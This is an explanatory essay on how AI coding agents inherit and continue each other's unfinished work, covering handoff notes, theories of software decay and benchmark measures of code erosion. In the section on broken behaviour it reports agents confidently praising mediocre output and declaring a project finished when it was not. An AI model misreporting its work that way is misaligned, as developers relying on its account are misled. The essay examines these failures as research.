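# How well AI agents can continue work that other agents left behind

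## What agents leave behind and how software decays

AI coding agents are programs that use a language model to read files, run commands and edit code with little or no human help. Developers now give them work that takes hours or days, longer than one run usually lasts. Several agents therefore work on a long project in turn, each continuing from the files the previous one left.

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug in how a program handles an unusual input. It finds the branch of code that cleans up the input value and changes it. It writes a throwaway script to try the change, then runs the project's test for that code, a small program that checks the code's output on chosen inputs. The test fails. The agent edits the branch again, then runs out of time. A new agent starts on the same bug and finds one altered source file, one scratch script and no explanation. The second edit may be right,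 partly right, or a dead end that the first agent was about to undo. To find out, the new agent has to read the same files and run the same checks again.

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) stopped an agent at fixed points in 75 programming tasks and froze the files, which produced 181 handoff situations. The work was unfinished in 110 of them, the code already passed the official tests in 61, and the edit had broken something that used to work in 10. A second agent should finish the work in the first case, leave it alone in the second and repair it in the third, but the frozen files aren't labeled to show which case applies. Handoff debt is the effort this second agent, the successor, spends rediscovering what the first agent, its predecessor, already knew.

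### Why an agent's memory has to live in files

A session is one continuous run of an agent. It ends when the agent finishes the task, runs out of time or fills its context window, which is the limited amount of text that a language model can take into account at once. The instructions, the contents of opened files, the output of commands and the agent's own earlier messages all take up space in the window. Nothing the agent works out during a session changes the underlying model, so that knowledge is lost when the session ends unless the agent has written it down somewhere.

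In *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), Anthropic engineers compare an agent's work across sessions to a software project staffed in shifts, where each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. They write that most complex projects do not fit into a single context window, so agents need a way to carry work from one session to the next.

Work passes from one agent to the next partly through the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, files and instructions and sets the rules for starting and stopping. The harness that KC and Budathoki used, for instance, let each successor run for at most four hours and 500 steps. A harness can also organise what each agent leaves for the next. In one early design, Anthropic had a first agent break a product description into a list of tasks. A coding agent then built one feature at a time and left files to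 carry the context into the next session.

Agent harnesses go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes them as collections of assumptions about what a model cannot do. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the end of its context window, so the engineers added context resets. An agent that stops early for this reason leaves a different kind of half-finished work from one that runs out of time, but in both cases its successor sees only the files.

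### What each kind of artifact can carry

Here, an artifact is anything an agent leaves behind when its session ends. Kinds of artifacts differ in what a later reader can get from them.

| Artifact | What a reader can learn from it | What the reader usually has to find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Code | What the program does now | Why it works this way, and what the author tried and dropped |
| Tests | What must hold, in the cases that someone thought of | Behaviour that nobody wrote a test for |
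| Handoff notes and commit messages (short texts attached to saved changes) | Reasons, failed attempts, open doubts | Anything that changed after the writing |
| Context files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | Standing rules and commands for the whole project | The state of the task in hand |
| Configuration | How to build and run the program, and with which settings | Why those settings and not others |

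Legibility is how easily and correctly a reader can tell from these artifacts what the program does, why it is written that way, what has been checked, and what remains to be done. Even a good program can make only the first of these clear. For example, a reader may understand what clean code with clear names does but not know whether anyone ran it on an empty file.

A sample note printed by KC and Budathoki shows that the other answers can take very little text. Its fields list the changed source file, the last test command and the result, which was a failed check on the edge case. In a few more lines, the predecessor describes the problem (an edge case in input handling), the work done (an adjusted branch), a doubt about whether the change preserves existing behaviour, and the next step, which is to inspect the failing check and revise. Even this note omits the reason for choosing that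 branch over another. The experiment's software filled in the file names and test results from its logs, and a language model wrote the rest. Successors were instructed to verify the note before relying on it.

Legibility depends on the reader. KC and Budathoki gave three different models the same notes and frozen files and found that no single format worked best for all three. Human programmers have long had the same problem. Parnas (1994) wrote in *Software Aging* that documentation that seems clear to its authors is often "about as clear as mud" to the programmer who has to maintain the code six months or six years later. So a claim that work is legible is incomplete unless it specifies the reader, what they know and how much time they have.

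### How human-built software decays

Research on inherited code is about fifty years older than coding agents. It starts from the puzzle of how software can decay when its bits do not wear out. Parnas, a software engineer, acknowledged that a program that was correct in 1960 is still correct today, but considered this beside the point. His own first product, from 1960, would still do its job perfectly if he could find the computer it ran on, but nobody would want to use it.

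From 1968, Meir Lehman studied how IBM developed its operating system OS/360, using data on some 26 releases, and generalised his findings into "laws" of software evolution. *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, Ramil and colleagues, 1997) lists eight. They apply to software that solves a real-world problem rather than, say, a purely mathematical one. Such a system must be continually adapted or it becomes less satisfactory (first stated in 1974). Its complexity increases unless someone works to reduce it (1974). Its functions must keep growing to satisfy users (1980), and its quality will appear to decline without rigorous maintenance (1996). Everyone who works with the system must maintain their mastery of it, which erodes if the system grows too fast (1980). The other three laws describe development as a feedback system that regulates its own pace.

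Lehman's laws of software evolution have less evidence behind them than the word "law" implies. The number of modules in OS/360 grew smoothly until about its 21st release. Growth then became erratic, shortly before IBM split the system into two successors. Lehman and colleagues later studied a financial transaction system that grew from 977 to 2,699 modules over 21 releases, and concluded only that the new data did not contradict the laws. Module counts measure growth directly but complexity and quality only indirectly. When researchers outside Lehman's circle later tested all eight laws, they could confirm only continuing change and continuing growth. For the other six, including increasing complexity, they found either contrary evidence or definitions too loose to test.

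Parnas distinguished two causes of software ageing. The first is lack of movement, when owners fail to update a product as its users' needs change. The second is "ignorant surgery", when people change a program without understanding its design. The designer usually has a simple concept in mind, and someone who knows it can find the places that a change should touch. People who don't know the concept make changes that contradict it, and readers then have to know both the original rules and all the exceptions. After enough such changes, Parnas argued, the original designers no longer understand the product, and the people who made the changes never did. Programs also grow, because adding new code is easier than modifying code that nobody understands well. Maintainers who feel short of time skip the documentation, so it stops matching the code and the next maintainers understand even less. Parnas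 based these arguments on long experience and offered no measurements of his own.

Perry and Wolf (1992), in *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*, made a similar distinction for a system's overall structure, by analogy with buildings. Architectural erosion comes from violating the architecture, as when a builder removes a load-bearing wall, and tends to cause outright failures. Architectural drift comes from insensitivity to the architecture. It rarely leads to disaster, but it obscures the system's form, which makes it easier for later workers to violate the architecture. *Understanding Architecture Erosion* (2021) uses "erosion" more broadly, for any divergence between the intended and the implemented architecture, whatever the cause.

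The economic version of the idea is now the best known. Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, reported on a small team that built finance software by growing a working prototype. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt", he wrote. He argued that a little debt speeds development so long as the team pays it back promptly with a rewrite, and that every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest. Programmers now use "technical debt" for almost any future burden created by a change that meets today's need. Cunningham described a narrower danger, a pile of immature code that worked and satisfied the customer but had grown too large for anyone to master. Everyone on his team kept a general knowledge of the whole program, about four megabytes of source code, and he credited repeated rewriting with keeping it understandable. The paper is an experience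 report on one project, with no comparison and no figures on cost.

### Measuring decay in a telephone switch

*Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 2001), from Bell Laboratories and its partners, was the first thorough attempt to measure the effect. It used the complete change history of a fifteen-year-old telephone switching system of about 100 million lines, on which more than 10,000 developers had worked. The paper defines a unit of code as decayed if it is harder to change than it should be, judged by the cost of the change, the time it takes and the quality of the result. Under this definition, code can be decayed even if it is correct. Code that is hard to change only because its task is hard does not count as decayed.

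The analysis covered one subsystem of about 100 modules and 2,500 files. The share of changes that touched more than one file rose from less than 2 percent in 1989 to more than 5 percent by 1996. At the end of 1988 the modules formed two clusters, each containing modules that programmers tended to change together. The distance between the clusters, relative to their spread, fell from 6.43 to 3.77 a year later and 3.56 by 1996, when the clusters were no longer visible. Across 54 features with records of working hours, changes that spread over more files took more effort, though the whole model explained only 38 percent of the variation in effort.

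The result on faults is the most instructive one for anyone who inherits code. The best model predicted a module's future faults by adding up its past changes, each with a weight:

$$\text{fault potential} \propto \sum_{\text{changes}} e^{-0.75 \times \text{age in years}} \times \log(\text{lines added and deleted})$$

A change made a year ago thus counts for a little under half as much as one of the same size made today. Once the model contained the size and date of each change, the module's length, its complexity and the number of developers who had worked on it added nothing to the prediction. *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History* (Graves, Karr and colleagues, 2000) reports this work on faults more fully, and likewise reports that measures of change history were generally more useful than measures of the code itself.

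Having many developers change the code did no measurable harm, which doesn't fit well with the idea of ignorant surgery. Eick and colleagues suggest that the company's strong programming standards may have absorbed the effect, and they note that a reorganisation of code ownership made the comparison less clear. They also note that some of the wider spread of changes could come from the subsystem's growth, and they found no dramatic, widespread decay in the product, which was still taking on new features. Unlike many repositories, theirs included a plain-English abstract of each requested modification and the reasons for it, written so that other developers could understand it.

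### Whether a program's theory can be written down

Parnas thought better documentation could cure the decay caused by people changing software they do not understand. He found most documentation incomplete, imprecise and badly organised, and he wanted to make it exact with a mathematical notation, though he granted that it would never be perfect. Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, had already argued that better documentation could not cure this decay, even in principle.

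*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes a compiler written by one group, A, that another group, B, wanted to extend to a slightly larger language on another computer. A gave B the full annotated program, extensive design documents and personal advice. But in several major cases, B proposed additions that ignored facilities the documents discussed at length, and that would have destroyed the compiler's "power and simplicity". The members of A spotted these problems at once and offered simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made it useless.

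The second case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factory production. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had the same documentation but regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

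Naur concluded from this that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that code and documents are secondary. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom having a theory of something means being able to do it well and also to explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program can explain how each part corresponds to something in the world, justify why each part is as it is, and see how a new demand resembles what the program already does.

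Naur's argument depends mainly on the last ability. To fit a change into a program well, a programmer must recognise which existing facility the new demand resembles, and Naur holds that rules cannot capture this likeness, just as they cannot capture the likeness between two faces or two tunes. Documents therefore cannot pass the ability on, and a newcomer has to learn it by working alongside people who have it. Naur considers a program dead when the team that holds its theory dissolves, even if the program still runs, and he calls reviving it from its documents alone "strictly impossible". A few lines later he softens this, calling revival costly and likely to produce a different theory from the original, and recommends that a new team discard the old text and solve the problem afresh.

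The two cases show only that certain readers with certain documents failed, which is weaker than the conclusion. Parnas offers a more ordinary explanation for B's failure, which is that the maintainer does not know where to look for information even when it is present. The philosophical step is stronger, but it rules out only a complete set of rules. It leaves open whether a reader with the code, the tests, honest notes and a program to experiment on could build a good enough theory of their own, and how long that would take.

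By Naur's definition, a program built by coding agents dies whenever a session ends, because the team that built it dissolves, so it needs reviving many times a week. If he is right, the damage should accumulate from session to session, however good the notes are. But if he is wrong, or if a language model can rebuild a serviceable theory of the program in a few minutes of reading, the only remaining problem is the time and compute needed to take over the work.

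### Tests, SWE-bench and cyclomatic complexity

Nearly all experiments on how well agents continue others' work use tests to decide whether the successor did the job. Developers and agents both run a project's visible tests as they work. The agent cannot see hidden tests, also called held-out tests, until it has finished, so it cannot shape its code to the exact checks. Tests can also catch regressions, which are failures in something that worked before the change, but only in behaviour that the tests cover.

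SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2024, made this a standard test. Each task comes from a real issue, usually a bug report, in an open-source Python project whose maintainers later fixed it. The agent receives the text of the issue and edits the project's files as they stood before the fix. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests on the result. Tests in the first group failed before the maintainers' fix and passed after it, so they show whether the agent solved the issue. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, and they check for regressions. A task counts as resolved only if both groups pass, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved. SWE-bench Verified is a subset that human programmers screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. KC and Budathoki drew their 75 tasks from it, choosing ones rated at between 15 minutes and four hours of work. They point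 out that passing the hidden tests shows that a patch is correct, but not whether anyone could maintain it.

For the shape of the code itself, researchers often use cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. It counts the independent routes through a function. This one computes a delivery fee:

```python
def fee(kg, express):
    if kg <= 0: return 0
    if kg > 20: return 30
    if express: return 15
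    return 5
```

The function has three decisions and four paths through it, so its complexity is 4. The quick rule for a single function is the number of decisions plus one. Formally, complexity is the number of edges in the function's graph minus the number of nodes, plus two. Here the three conditions, four return statements and one common exit make eight nodes, joined by ten edges, and 10 − 8 + 2 = 4. A function with no decisions scores 1. One that scores 40 has so many paths that a reader can hardly keep track of them, and a tester needs dozens of inputs to cover them.

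The number doesn't reflect names, comments, or the reason the fee jumps at 20 kilograms. It also tends to rise with length. In the telephone switch data, Eick and colleagues found that most standard complexity metrics were almost perfectly correlated with the number of lines, so a program's total complexity may rise simply because the program is getting longer. Measuring a share instead of a total partly corrects for this. Two measures of agent-written code are shares. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity in functions that are already too complex, and verbosity is the share of its lines that are duplicated or needless.

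## Five views of what makes inherited agent work hard to continue

Some researchers think inherited agent work is hard to continue because of how the code is structured, and they measure structural erosion and verbosity. Other researchers and engineers blame broken behaviour, missing records or the limits of today's models, or worry most about the people responsible for software they did not write. Many hold more than one of these views. They disagree mainly about whether an agent should tidy the code, run the old tests, write notes or do none of these before it stops.

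### Every patch narrows the next one

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that every design decision is "a compromise with unknown future requirements". The benchmark has agents extend their own programs as the specification grows. In one task, agents build a tool that searches source code. The first version finds exact text and simple character patterns in Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++. The third also matches code by its structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages.

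An agent can satisfy the first specification by writing its rules for Python directly into the search code. But the second and fifth versions add languages, and each new language then requires rewrites that a general interface for languages would have avoided. If the search is built around character patterns, the whole design has to change at the third version.

According to Orlanski and colleagues, agents tend to patch new logic into existing functions when they should spread it over several focused ones. In one solution to the search task, a function reached 117 lines, with a branch for every kind of rule and every source of matches inside a single loop. Each branch was a small, sensible change when the agent made it, but together they leave the next agent fewer places to add new code. The pass rate can hold steady while the code becomes harder to extend, so tests don't reveal the problem.

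Parnas and Lehman described much the same process in human teams. Part of the argument that agents make it worse is that they imitate existing code. In *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), an OpenAI engineer describes a product written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including poor ones, so a shortcut could soon become the convention. At first the team spent every Friday cleaning up, but found that this did not scale. It then wrote its principles into the repository and had agents look for deviations and propose small repairs. It also restricted which parts of the program could depend on which others, and used software to enforce the rules. Lopopolo says companies usually wait until they have hundreds of engineers before adopting such a strict architecture.

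Speed makes the problem worse. Lopopolo's team, which began with three engineers, merged about 1,500 sets of changes in five months. Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues that teams that speed up without good delivery practices get "an acceleration of technical debt" (quoted in a web digest, *Martin Fowler: AI Accelerates Debt, Not Just Velocity*, 2026).

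Another view is that inherited work is hard to continue because agents lack memory. *The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (2026), from a series by Thoughtworks technologists, describes an application of about 150,000 lines that agents wrote for a single developer. The file that handled its stored data grew to 17,155 lines, with the same request code repeated in every query. A human engineer would learn their way around such a file over time, but an agent has to read it again in every session, and its owner pays for each token, the small unit of text by which providers charge. The article recommends spending tokens on refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does, to make every later change cheaper. The developer's harness already included a refactoring step, but it had not led the agent to improve this file.

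All this matters to the next agent only if messy code is hard for a machine to work with. CodeScene, a company that sells code-analysis software, says the coding decisions that confuse human programmers also confuse AI. It says agents work in "self-harm mode" because they write code that later agents cannot handle. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that compared programmers' brain activity with language models' uncertainty about the next piece of text. People and models struggled with similar passages. If that holds generally, fifty years of advice on readable code applies to agents too. Borg and Tornhill work for CodeScene, and the paper uses the company's own code-quality score, so the company has a financial interest in the conclusion.

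### Behaviour that no longer works

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, think the main worry should mostly be inherited test failures rather than how the code is structured. They divide technical debt into code debt and inherited test failures. Code debt is code that works but is hard to build on, perhaps because it touches more files than necessary or adds dependencies. An inherited test failure is a test of earlier work that already fails in the code a later task starts from. Better-written code would fix code debt, but inherited test failures call for checking after every change that everything that used to work still does.

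The argument is based on how agents treat the code they find. In one case, an agent had to add a function that reads a list of file changes from a string, and its version wrongly dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines. When the same agent later had to make another part of the library accept strings, it found its earlier code and reused the faulty step. The mistake was in a single short, readable line, so tidying the code would not have helped, and a clumsy but correct function would have been better to inherit.

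A successor also has little reason to look for such faults, because its instructions describe a new task and don't mention that the previous one went wrong. It can't rely on its predecessor's opinion of the work either. Engineers at Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own output confidently even when a person can see that it is mediocre. Late in a project, an agent would sometimes see that earlier sessions had made progress and declare the whole job done.

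Pan and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep the tests of all earlier tasks and run them after every change an agent makes. They think this protects later work better than reviewing agents' code for style or structure. They also object to judging debt by measures such as complexity, and would instead judge it by how well the next agent does when it starts from the code. Researchers still dispute how useful such measures are as a guide to maintainability. Eick and colleagues had similarly defined decay by its consequences.

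However, existing tests do not catch behavioural drift, which is a small difference in what code does, such as a changed default value or type of error. Code can also pass every test and still cause problems for the next agent, as another of Pan and colleagues' cases shows. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which had dropped some names that the library used. The human developers had defined replacements once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that its task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. The project's later code relied on the file-wide names, so it crashed in the agent's version.

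Pan and colleagues describe this as a fix that treated the symptoms and left a requirement unmet. Orlanski and colleagues could equally cite it as a local patch that narrowed the options for later work. No tested behaviour was broken when the agent finished, so a rule that old tests must keep passing would have allowed the change.

### Missing reasons and evidence

KC and Budathoki imagine two agents that leave the same files behind. One successor continues at once, while the other spends dozens of steps working out what the scratch files were for. Since the files are identical, the difference must come from what the successors know about the earlier work, not from how tidy or correct the files are.

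KC and Budathoki expect this knowledge to matter most after a failed check. By then the predecessor has run a command, seen what went wrong and changed something in response, but the files record only the change. The successor can't tell what its predecessor tested or what failed, so it reruns checks and repeats the reasoning. Its short prompt uses few tokens at the start, but the repeated work adds more later.

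Failed attempts are the clearest example of what code leaves out. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes using Anthropic's model Claude to build a program that predicts properties of the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. Mishra-Sharma, an Anthropic researcher, recommends keeping a progress file that lists failed approaches and why they failed, because otherwise later sessions "will re-attempt the same dead ends". A sample entry records that the agent tried a numerical method called Tsit5, found the equations too stiff for it, and switched to Kvaerno5. (Stiff equations force some methods to take impractically small steps.) Someone reading the finished program, however clean its code, would see only Kvaerno5. An agent trying to speed it up could reasonably try Tsit5 again and waste an afternoon.

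Lopopolo extends the point from single tasks to everything a team knows. He writes that anything an agent can't access while running "effectively doesn't exist" for it. If engineers settle a design question in a chat thread, an agent has no more access to the answer than someone who joins the company three months later. His team therefore moved plans, decisions and known problems into the repository. Engineers at Anthropic found that when an agent ran out of context halfway through a feature without leaving such records, the next session had to guess what had happened and spent a long time getting the basic application to work again.

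This claim is mainly about how much work the successor must do. KC and Budathoki grant that a strong successor may reconstruct the state of the work and solve the task without any record, and that a weak one may fail even with a good note. They also warn that a successor can trust its predecessor's account too much. A record may lose accuracy as it passes through many sessions. Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, describes agents repeatedly summarising goals until the original intention is no longer clear.

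### The case for disposable code

Each of these diagnoses assumes that somebody has to continue from the inherited code, and some engineers question that. They argue that if a model can write a program in an hour, preserving last month's version may not be worth much effort, and that messy code matters less now if next year's model can untangle any of it.

In *Writing code is cheap now*, Willison recalls that a few hundred lines of clean, tested code used to take most developers a full day or more. Teams learned to design, estimate and plan carefully to avoid wasting that time. Once code takes far less time to write, those habits need a new justification. According to a talk summary by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), Willison suggests preparing a strong set of tests, generating three implementations, and comparing which one best preserves the required behaviour. The team would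 then keep the tests and treat the code more like compiler output, which programmers regenerate from the source and rarely edit by hand.

Lopopolo's team already does this on a small scale. When Codex could not easily inspect how a public library behaved, the team sometimes found it less work to have the agent write the part they needed. For example, the agent wrote a helper that applies an operation to many items while limiting how many run at once. Its tests covered every line, and it fitted the product's monitoring.

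Cleaning up old code may also be getting faster. *AI-assisted refactoring economics*, a page on the reference site sysdesign-wiki, quotes a February 2026 post by the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The company reported that AI made one phase of a repetitive restructuring five to seven times faster and saved an estimated 300 to 350 engineering hours. If such savings continue to grow, a team that puts off cleanup may spend less time on it later, whereas debt normally grows the longer it is left.

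Anthropic's experience with its own harnesses supports the idea that some handoff problems are temporary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop early, so an engineer at Anthropic used context resets to compensate. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, so he removed the resets and let one session run through the whole build. With Opus 4.6, he also stopped dividing the work into short stages. He kept an agent that planned the product first, because the builder attempted too little without it, and a separate agent that checked the result, because it still helped on the hardest tasks.

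Monperrus (2026) makes the most complete argument against having people read the code, in *The End of Code Review*. In code review, a colleague reads each change before it joins the project. Monperrus argues that agents can now serve all its usual purposes (finding defects, enforcing conventions, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes) at lower cost. A person usually reads only the changed lines, while an agent can also read the complete files, the tests and the history of each function, then write a correction and test it. He cites the rise in SWE-bench results from under 2 percent to over 70 percent in roughly two years.

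Monperrus considers it a dead end to have agents write code and require people to review it. Reviewers faced with large amounts of plausible code approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. The review queue also grows with the agents' output, which leaves less time for each change. He would have independent agents review the code, while developers write precise requirements and step in where an agent is uncertain or the stakes are high. People would still decide on risky changes, new architecture and regulated code.

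The benchmark scores give Monperrus's argument less support than it needs. SWE-bench tasks start from code that human maintainers kept in order, so a high score shows that an agent can repair such code, but not that agents can keep extending whatever other agents leave them.

Disposable code also risks losing behaviour that users depend on, because a regenerated program is only sure to preserve what the tests or specification describe. A team could write a fuller specification, but it would outlast every session, and later agents would have to understand it, trust it and keep it up to date, just as they do with inherited code. This extra work hardly matters for a small helper function, but it might be most of the work for a product of a million lines. Lopopolo's team says that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", yet it still maintains its repository with daily cleaning.

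Naur also advised new teams to throw old programs away, because he thought nobody could recover a program's theory from its text. Supporters of disposable code instead think the text is so easy to produce that nobody needs to recover the theory, as long as someone has written down what the program must do.

### People who have to answer for the code

Even if agents could extend their own work indefinitely, someone would still have to decide whether a hospital may use the program, explain to a customer why it lost an order, or take over when the agents got stuck. Thoughtworks (2026) warns of "cognitive debt", a widening gap between people and their software systems as AI generates more of the code. This debt could grow even if the code were tidy and passed every test, because it depends on what people understand.

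Monperrus cites some of the best evidence for this worry, although he draws the opposite conclusion. Research at Microsoft found that code review rarely catches deep errors in logic and is mainly valuable for spreading knowledge and making code easier to maintain. He thinks this weakens the case for human review. But if review is how a team comes to understand its own program, a team that gives it up loses something that better bug-finding cannot replace. He answers that agents can write explanations and summaries of the architecture on demand. He also concedes that the informal conversations through which colleagues pass on unwritten knowledge are at risk, and recommends pair programming and mentoring to compensate. On Naur's account, the loss would be serious because documents cannot carry a program's theory.

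Responsibility is also a problem, because legal and organisational rules assume that a named person made the decision. An agent that judges technical quality might approve a new form of data collection without noticing that it violates users' reasonable expectations of privacy. Monperrus answers this objection by saying that ethical scrutiny belongs in writing requirements and in monitoring after release. That works only if the people who set the requirements can check whether the program meets them without relying on the word of the agents that built it.

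Even willing readers have limited time. Osmani says that a person auditing 24 hours of an agent's activity will miss what matters if they have only raw logs to scroll through. He recommends that agents leave smaller, structured records, such as separate changes and test runs. A good record helped Mishra-Sharma, whose project involved a solver outside his own field. He learned a surprising amount of the physics by following the short messages that Claude attached to each saved change.

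Few people who hold this view want to inspect every line. *Harness Engineering – first thoughts*, a response to Lopopolo on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, argues that a good harness should direct human input to where it matters most and need not try to eliminate it. Laycock likewise described a significant need for people to set up suitable practices and technical controls, IT Brief UK reported.

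Lopopolo's team instead optimises its repository first to be legible to Codex, and people may review changes but don't have to. The team accepts code that is correct, maintainable and legible to later agents, even if it doesn't suit human taste. If Borg and colleagues are right that people and models struggle with the same things, a repository that suits Codex should also suit an engineer. But it could still contain too much for an engineer to read, since an agent can read in minutes what would take a person weeks.

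### Where the views fit together and where they conflict

One team can act on nearly all of these ideas. Lopopolo's team cleans its code continuously, keeps its reasons in the repository, makes human review optional and rewrites outside code when that takes less work. Willison stresses how little effort code now takes to write, but he also writes in *AI should help us produce better code* that "shipping worse code with agents is a choice". He says a team whose quality drops should find the cause and fix it. The two positions support each other, because code that takes little effort to write also takes little effort to clean up. A handoff note that names the last failing test addresses both the worry about missing records and the worry about broken behaviour.

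The conflict between Orlanski and Pan is harder to settle. If Pan and colleagues are right, restructuring code that already passes its tests does little for the next agent, whereas if Orlanski and colleagues are right, passing tests is weak evidence that the code is in good condition. Part of the disagreement may come from their starting points. Orlanski's agents begin with an empty folder and have to build on their own architecture, while Pan's agents make three successive changes to established projects, where human developers had already made the main design decisions. Poor design may also take more than three changes to cause problems.

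Disposable code and human understanding are the hardest to combine. Each time a team regenerates a program, what its engineers learned about the old code loses much of its value. They could still understand the specification, but when the program did something unexpected, they would be reading its code for the first time.

Several factual questions divide these views:

1. **Does code get worse as agents keep extending it?** The argument from decay predicts that structural erosion and verbosity will rise, and not merely that programs will grow.
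2. **Is agent-written code a worse starting point than human-written code?** To find out, researchers have to give agents the same later task on both kinds of code, and separate code that merely looks worse from code that already fails its tests.
3. **Does tidier code help the next agent?** Code might become uglier without costing a machine reader anything. The most direct test changes the structure of a program and leaves its behaviour alone.
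4. **How much do handoff notes save the next agent?** Notes might help a successor finish tasks that it would otherwise fail, or only let it finish sooner. If the benefit is mostly speed, it will matter less as models become cheaper to run.
5. **Do notes, instructions and documents stay true as agents rewrite them?** A successor that believes an outdated note may do worse than one with no note at all.
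6. **What happens in long unattended builds?** Small faults could pile up over hundreds of sessions until progress stops, or good tests and regular cleaning could keep them in check.
7. **Can people still read and take over what agents build?** Success by later agents cannot settle this. Researchers have to put the work in front of human readers and see what they understand, how long it takes them, and whether they can change it safely.

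## Does code get worse as agents keep extending it?

Most coding benchmarks give an agent one task on code that people wrote, grade the result, and discard it. To find out whether code gets worse, researchers have to keep the agent's changes and set further tasks that build on them. In 2026, several groups built benchmarks that do this, but most mainly record whether tests pass. SlopCodeBench also measures the code's structure after every step, so it is the most direct test so far of the argument that each patch limits the options for the next.

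### Living with an early design

Orlanski and colleagues released SlopCodeBench in March 2026 and later revised it. They wrote 36 problems by hand and divided them into 196 checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. At the first checkpoint, an agent builds a program in an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, a fresh session gets a new specification and the folder as the previous session left it, but not the earlier conversation. The specification covers only what the program must accept and produce, so the agent must choose the internal design. The agent sees a few examples but none of the tests.

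In the code-search task, the third checkpoint shows how an early choice that looks harmless can constrain later ones. The program now has to support searches for patterns such as `print($X)`, where `$X` stands for any single piece of code, and report what `$X` matched and where. Suppose the first session represented each match as a stretch of text with a start and an end, which was all the first specification needed. The agent now has to either change every function that handles matches so that it also carries the captured pieces, or write a second set of functions alongside the first. The fourth checkpoint adds automatic fixes on top of whichever solution the agent chose.

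In another task, agents build a command-line tool for managing computing resources. Claude Opus 4.7's first version had a 38-line main function that used a standard Python library to read command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the agent had replaced the library with its own loop. Seven options each had separate branches for the two ways of passing a value, such as `--role x` and `--role=x`, and the agent had not written a shared helper for them in any session. The main function had grown to 240 lines, and its cyclomatic complexity had risen from 13 to 92.

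### How the two measures work

To calculate structural erosion, Orlanski and colleagues first give every function a mass, where CC is its cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is its number of source lines:

$$\text{mass} = \text{CC} \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}}$$

The square root keeps long but simple functions from dominating the result. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

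$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\text{mass of functions with CC} > 10}{\text{mass of all functions}}$$

Take a program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| B | 8 | 25 | 8 × 5 = 40 |
| C | 20 | 100 | 20 × 10 = 200 |

Only C has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 200/256, or 0.78. If an agent splits C into four functions, each with a complexity of 6 and 25 lines, erosion falls to 0, though the program still makes about as many decisions. Erosion would be 0 whether the split made those decisions easier to follow or forced the reader to jump between four functions. The threshold can also cause large swings in small programs, where one extra `if` can raise a function's complexity from 10 to 11 and add its whole mass to the eroded share.

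Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of needless code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. If 30 lines of a 200-line program match a pattern and 20 are duplicates, including 10 that also match a pattern, verbosity is 40/200, or 0.20.

### What happened over successive checkpoints

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models with a prompt that told them only to solve the specification completely. Erosion rose over the course of a problem in 77 percent of runs, and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7, though it would rise in almost any growing program.

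Verbosity grew almost entirely because the agents increasingly copied code that they could have shared. Duplication grew by 96 percent, while their line-by-line habits hardly changed, with the density of needless patterns growing by only 0.3 percent.

Across all models, the pass rate on core tests also fell, from 64.6 percent at the first checkpoint to 35.5 percent at the last, while the average cost per checkpoint grew 2.2 times. Core tests cover behaviour that the specification explicitly states or shows. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on them, with 67.3 percent. The strictest score requires a checkpoint's code to pass all its own tests and all the tests from earlier checkpoints. GPT 5.5 did best on this score, passing 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8 percent), and no model completed a whole problem.

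Decay doesn't explain most of the low strict scores, because agents also did badly before they had inherited any code. The ratios Orlanski and colleagues report imply that agents passed all of a checkpoint's new tests about 26 percent of the time at the start and about 7 percent at the end. Even the first checkpoint is hard because the hidden tests include edge cases that agents have to infer from the specification. Only the fall from 26 to 7 percent could come from decay, and it may also have happened because later checkpoints are harder.

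### Is the comparison with human code fair?

To see whether human projects get worse in the same way, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories. They sampled up to 30 commits from each repository's history, 13,667 in all.

| | Agent programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
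| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Share with rising erosion | 77% | 53% |
| Share with rising verbosity | 75.5% | 68% |

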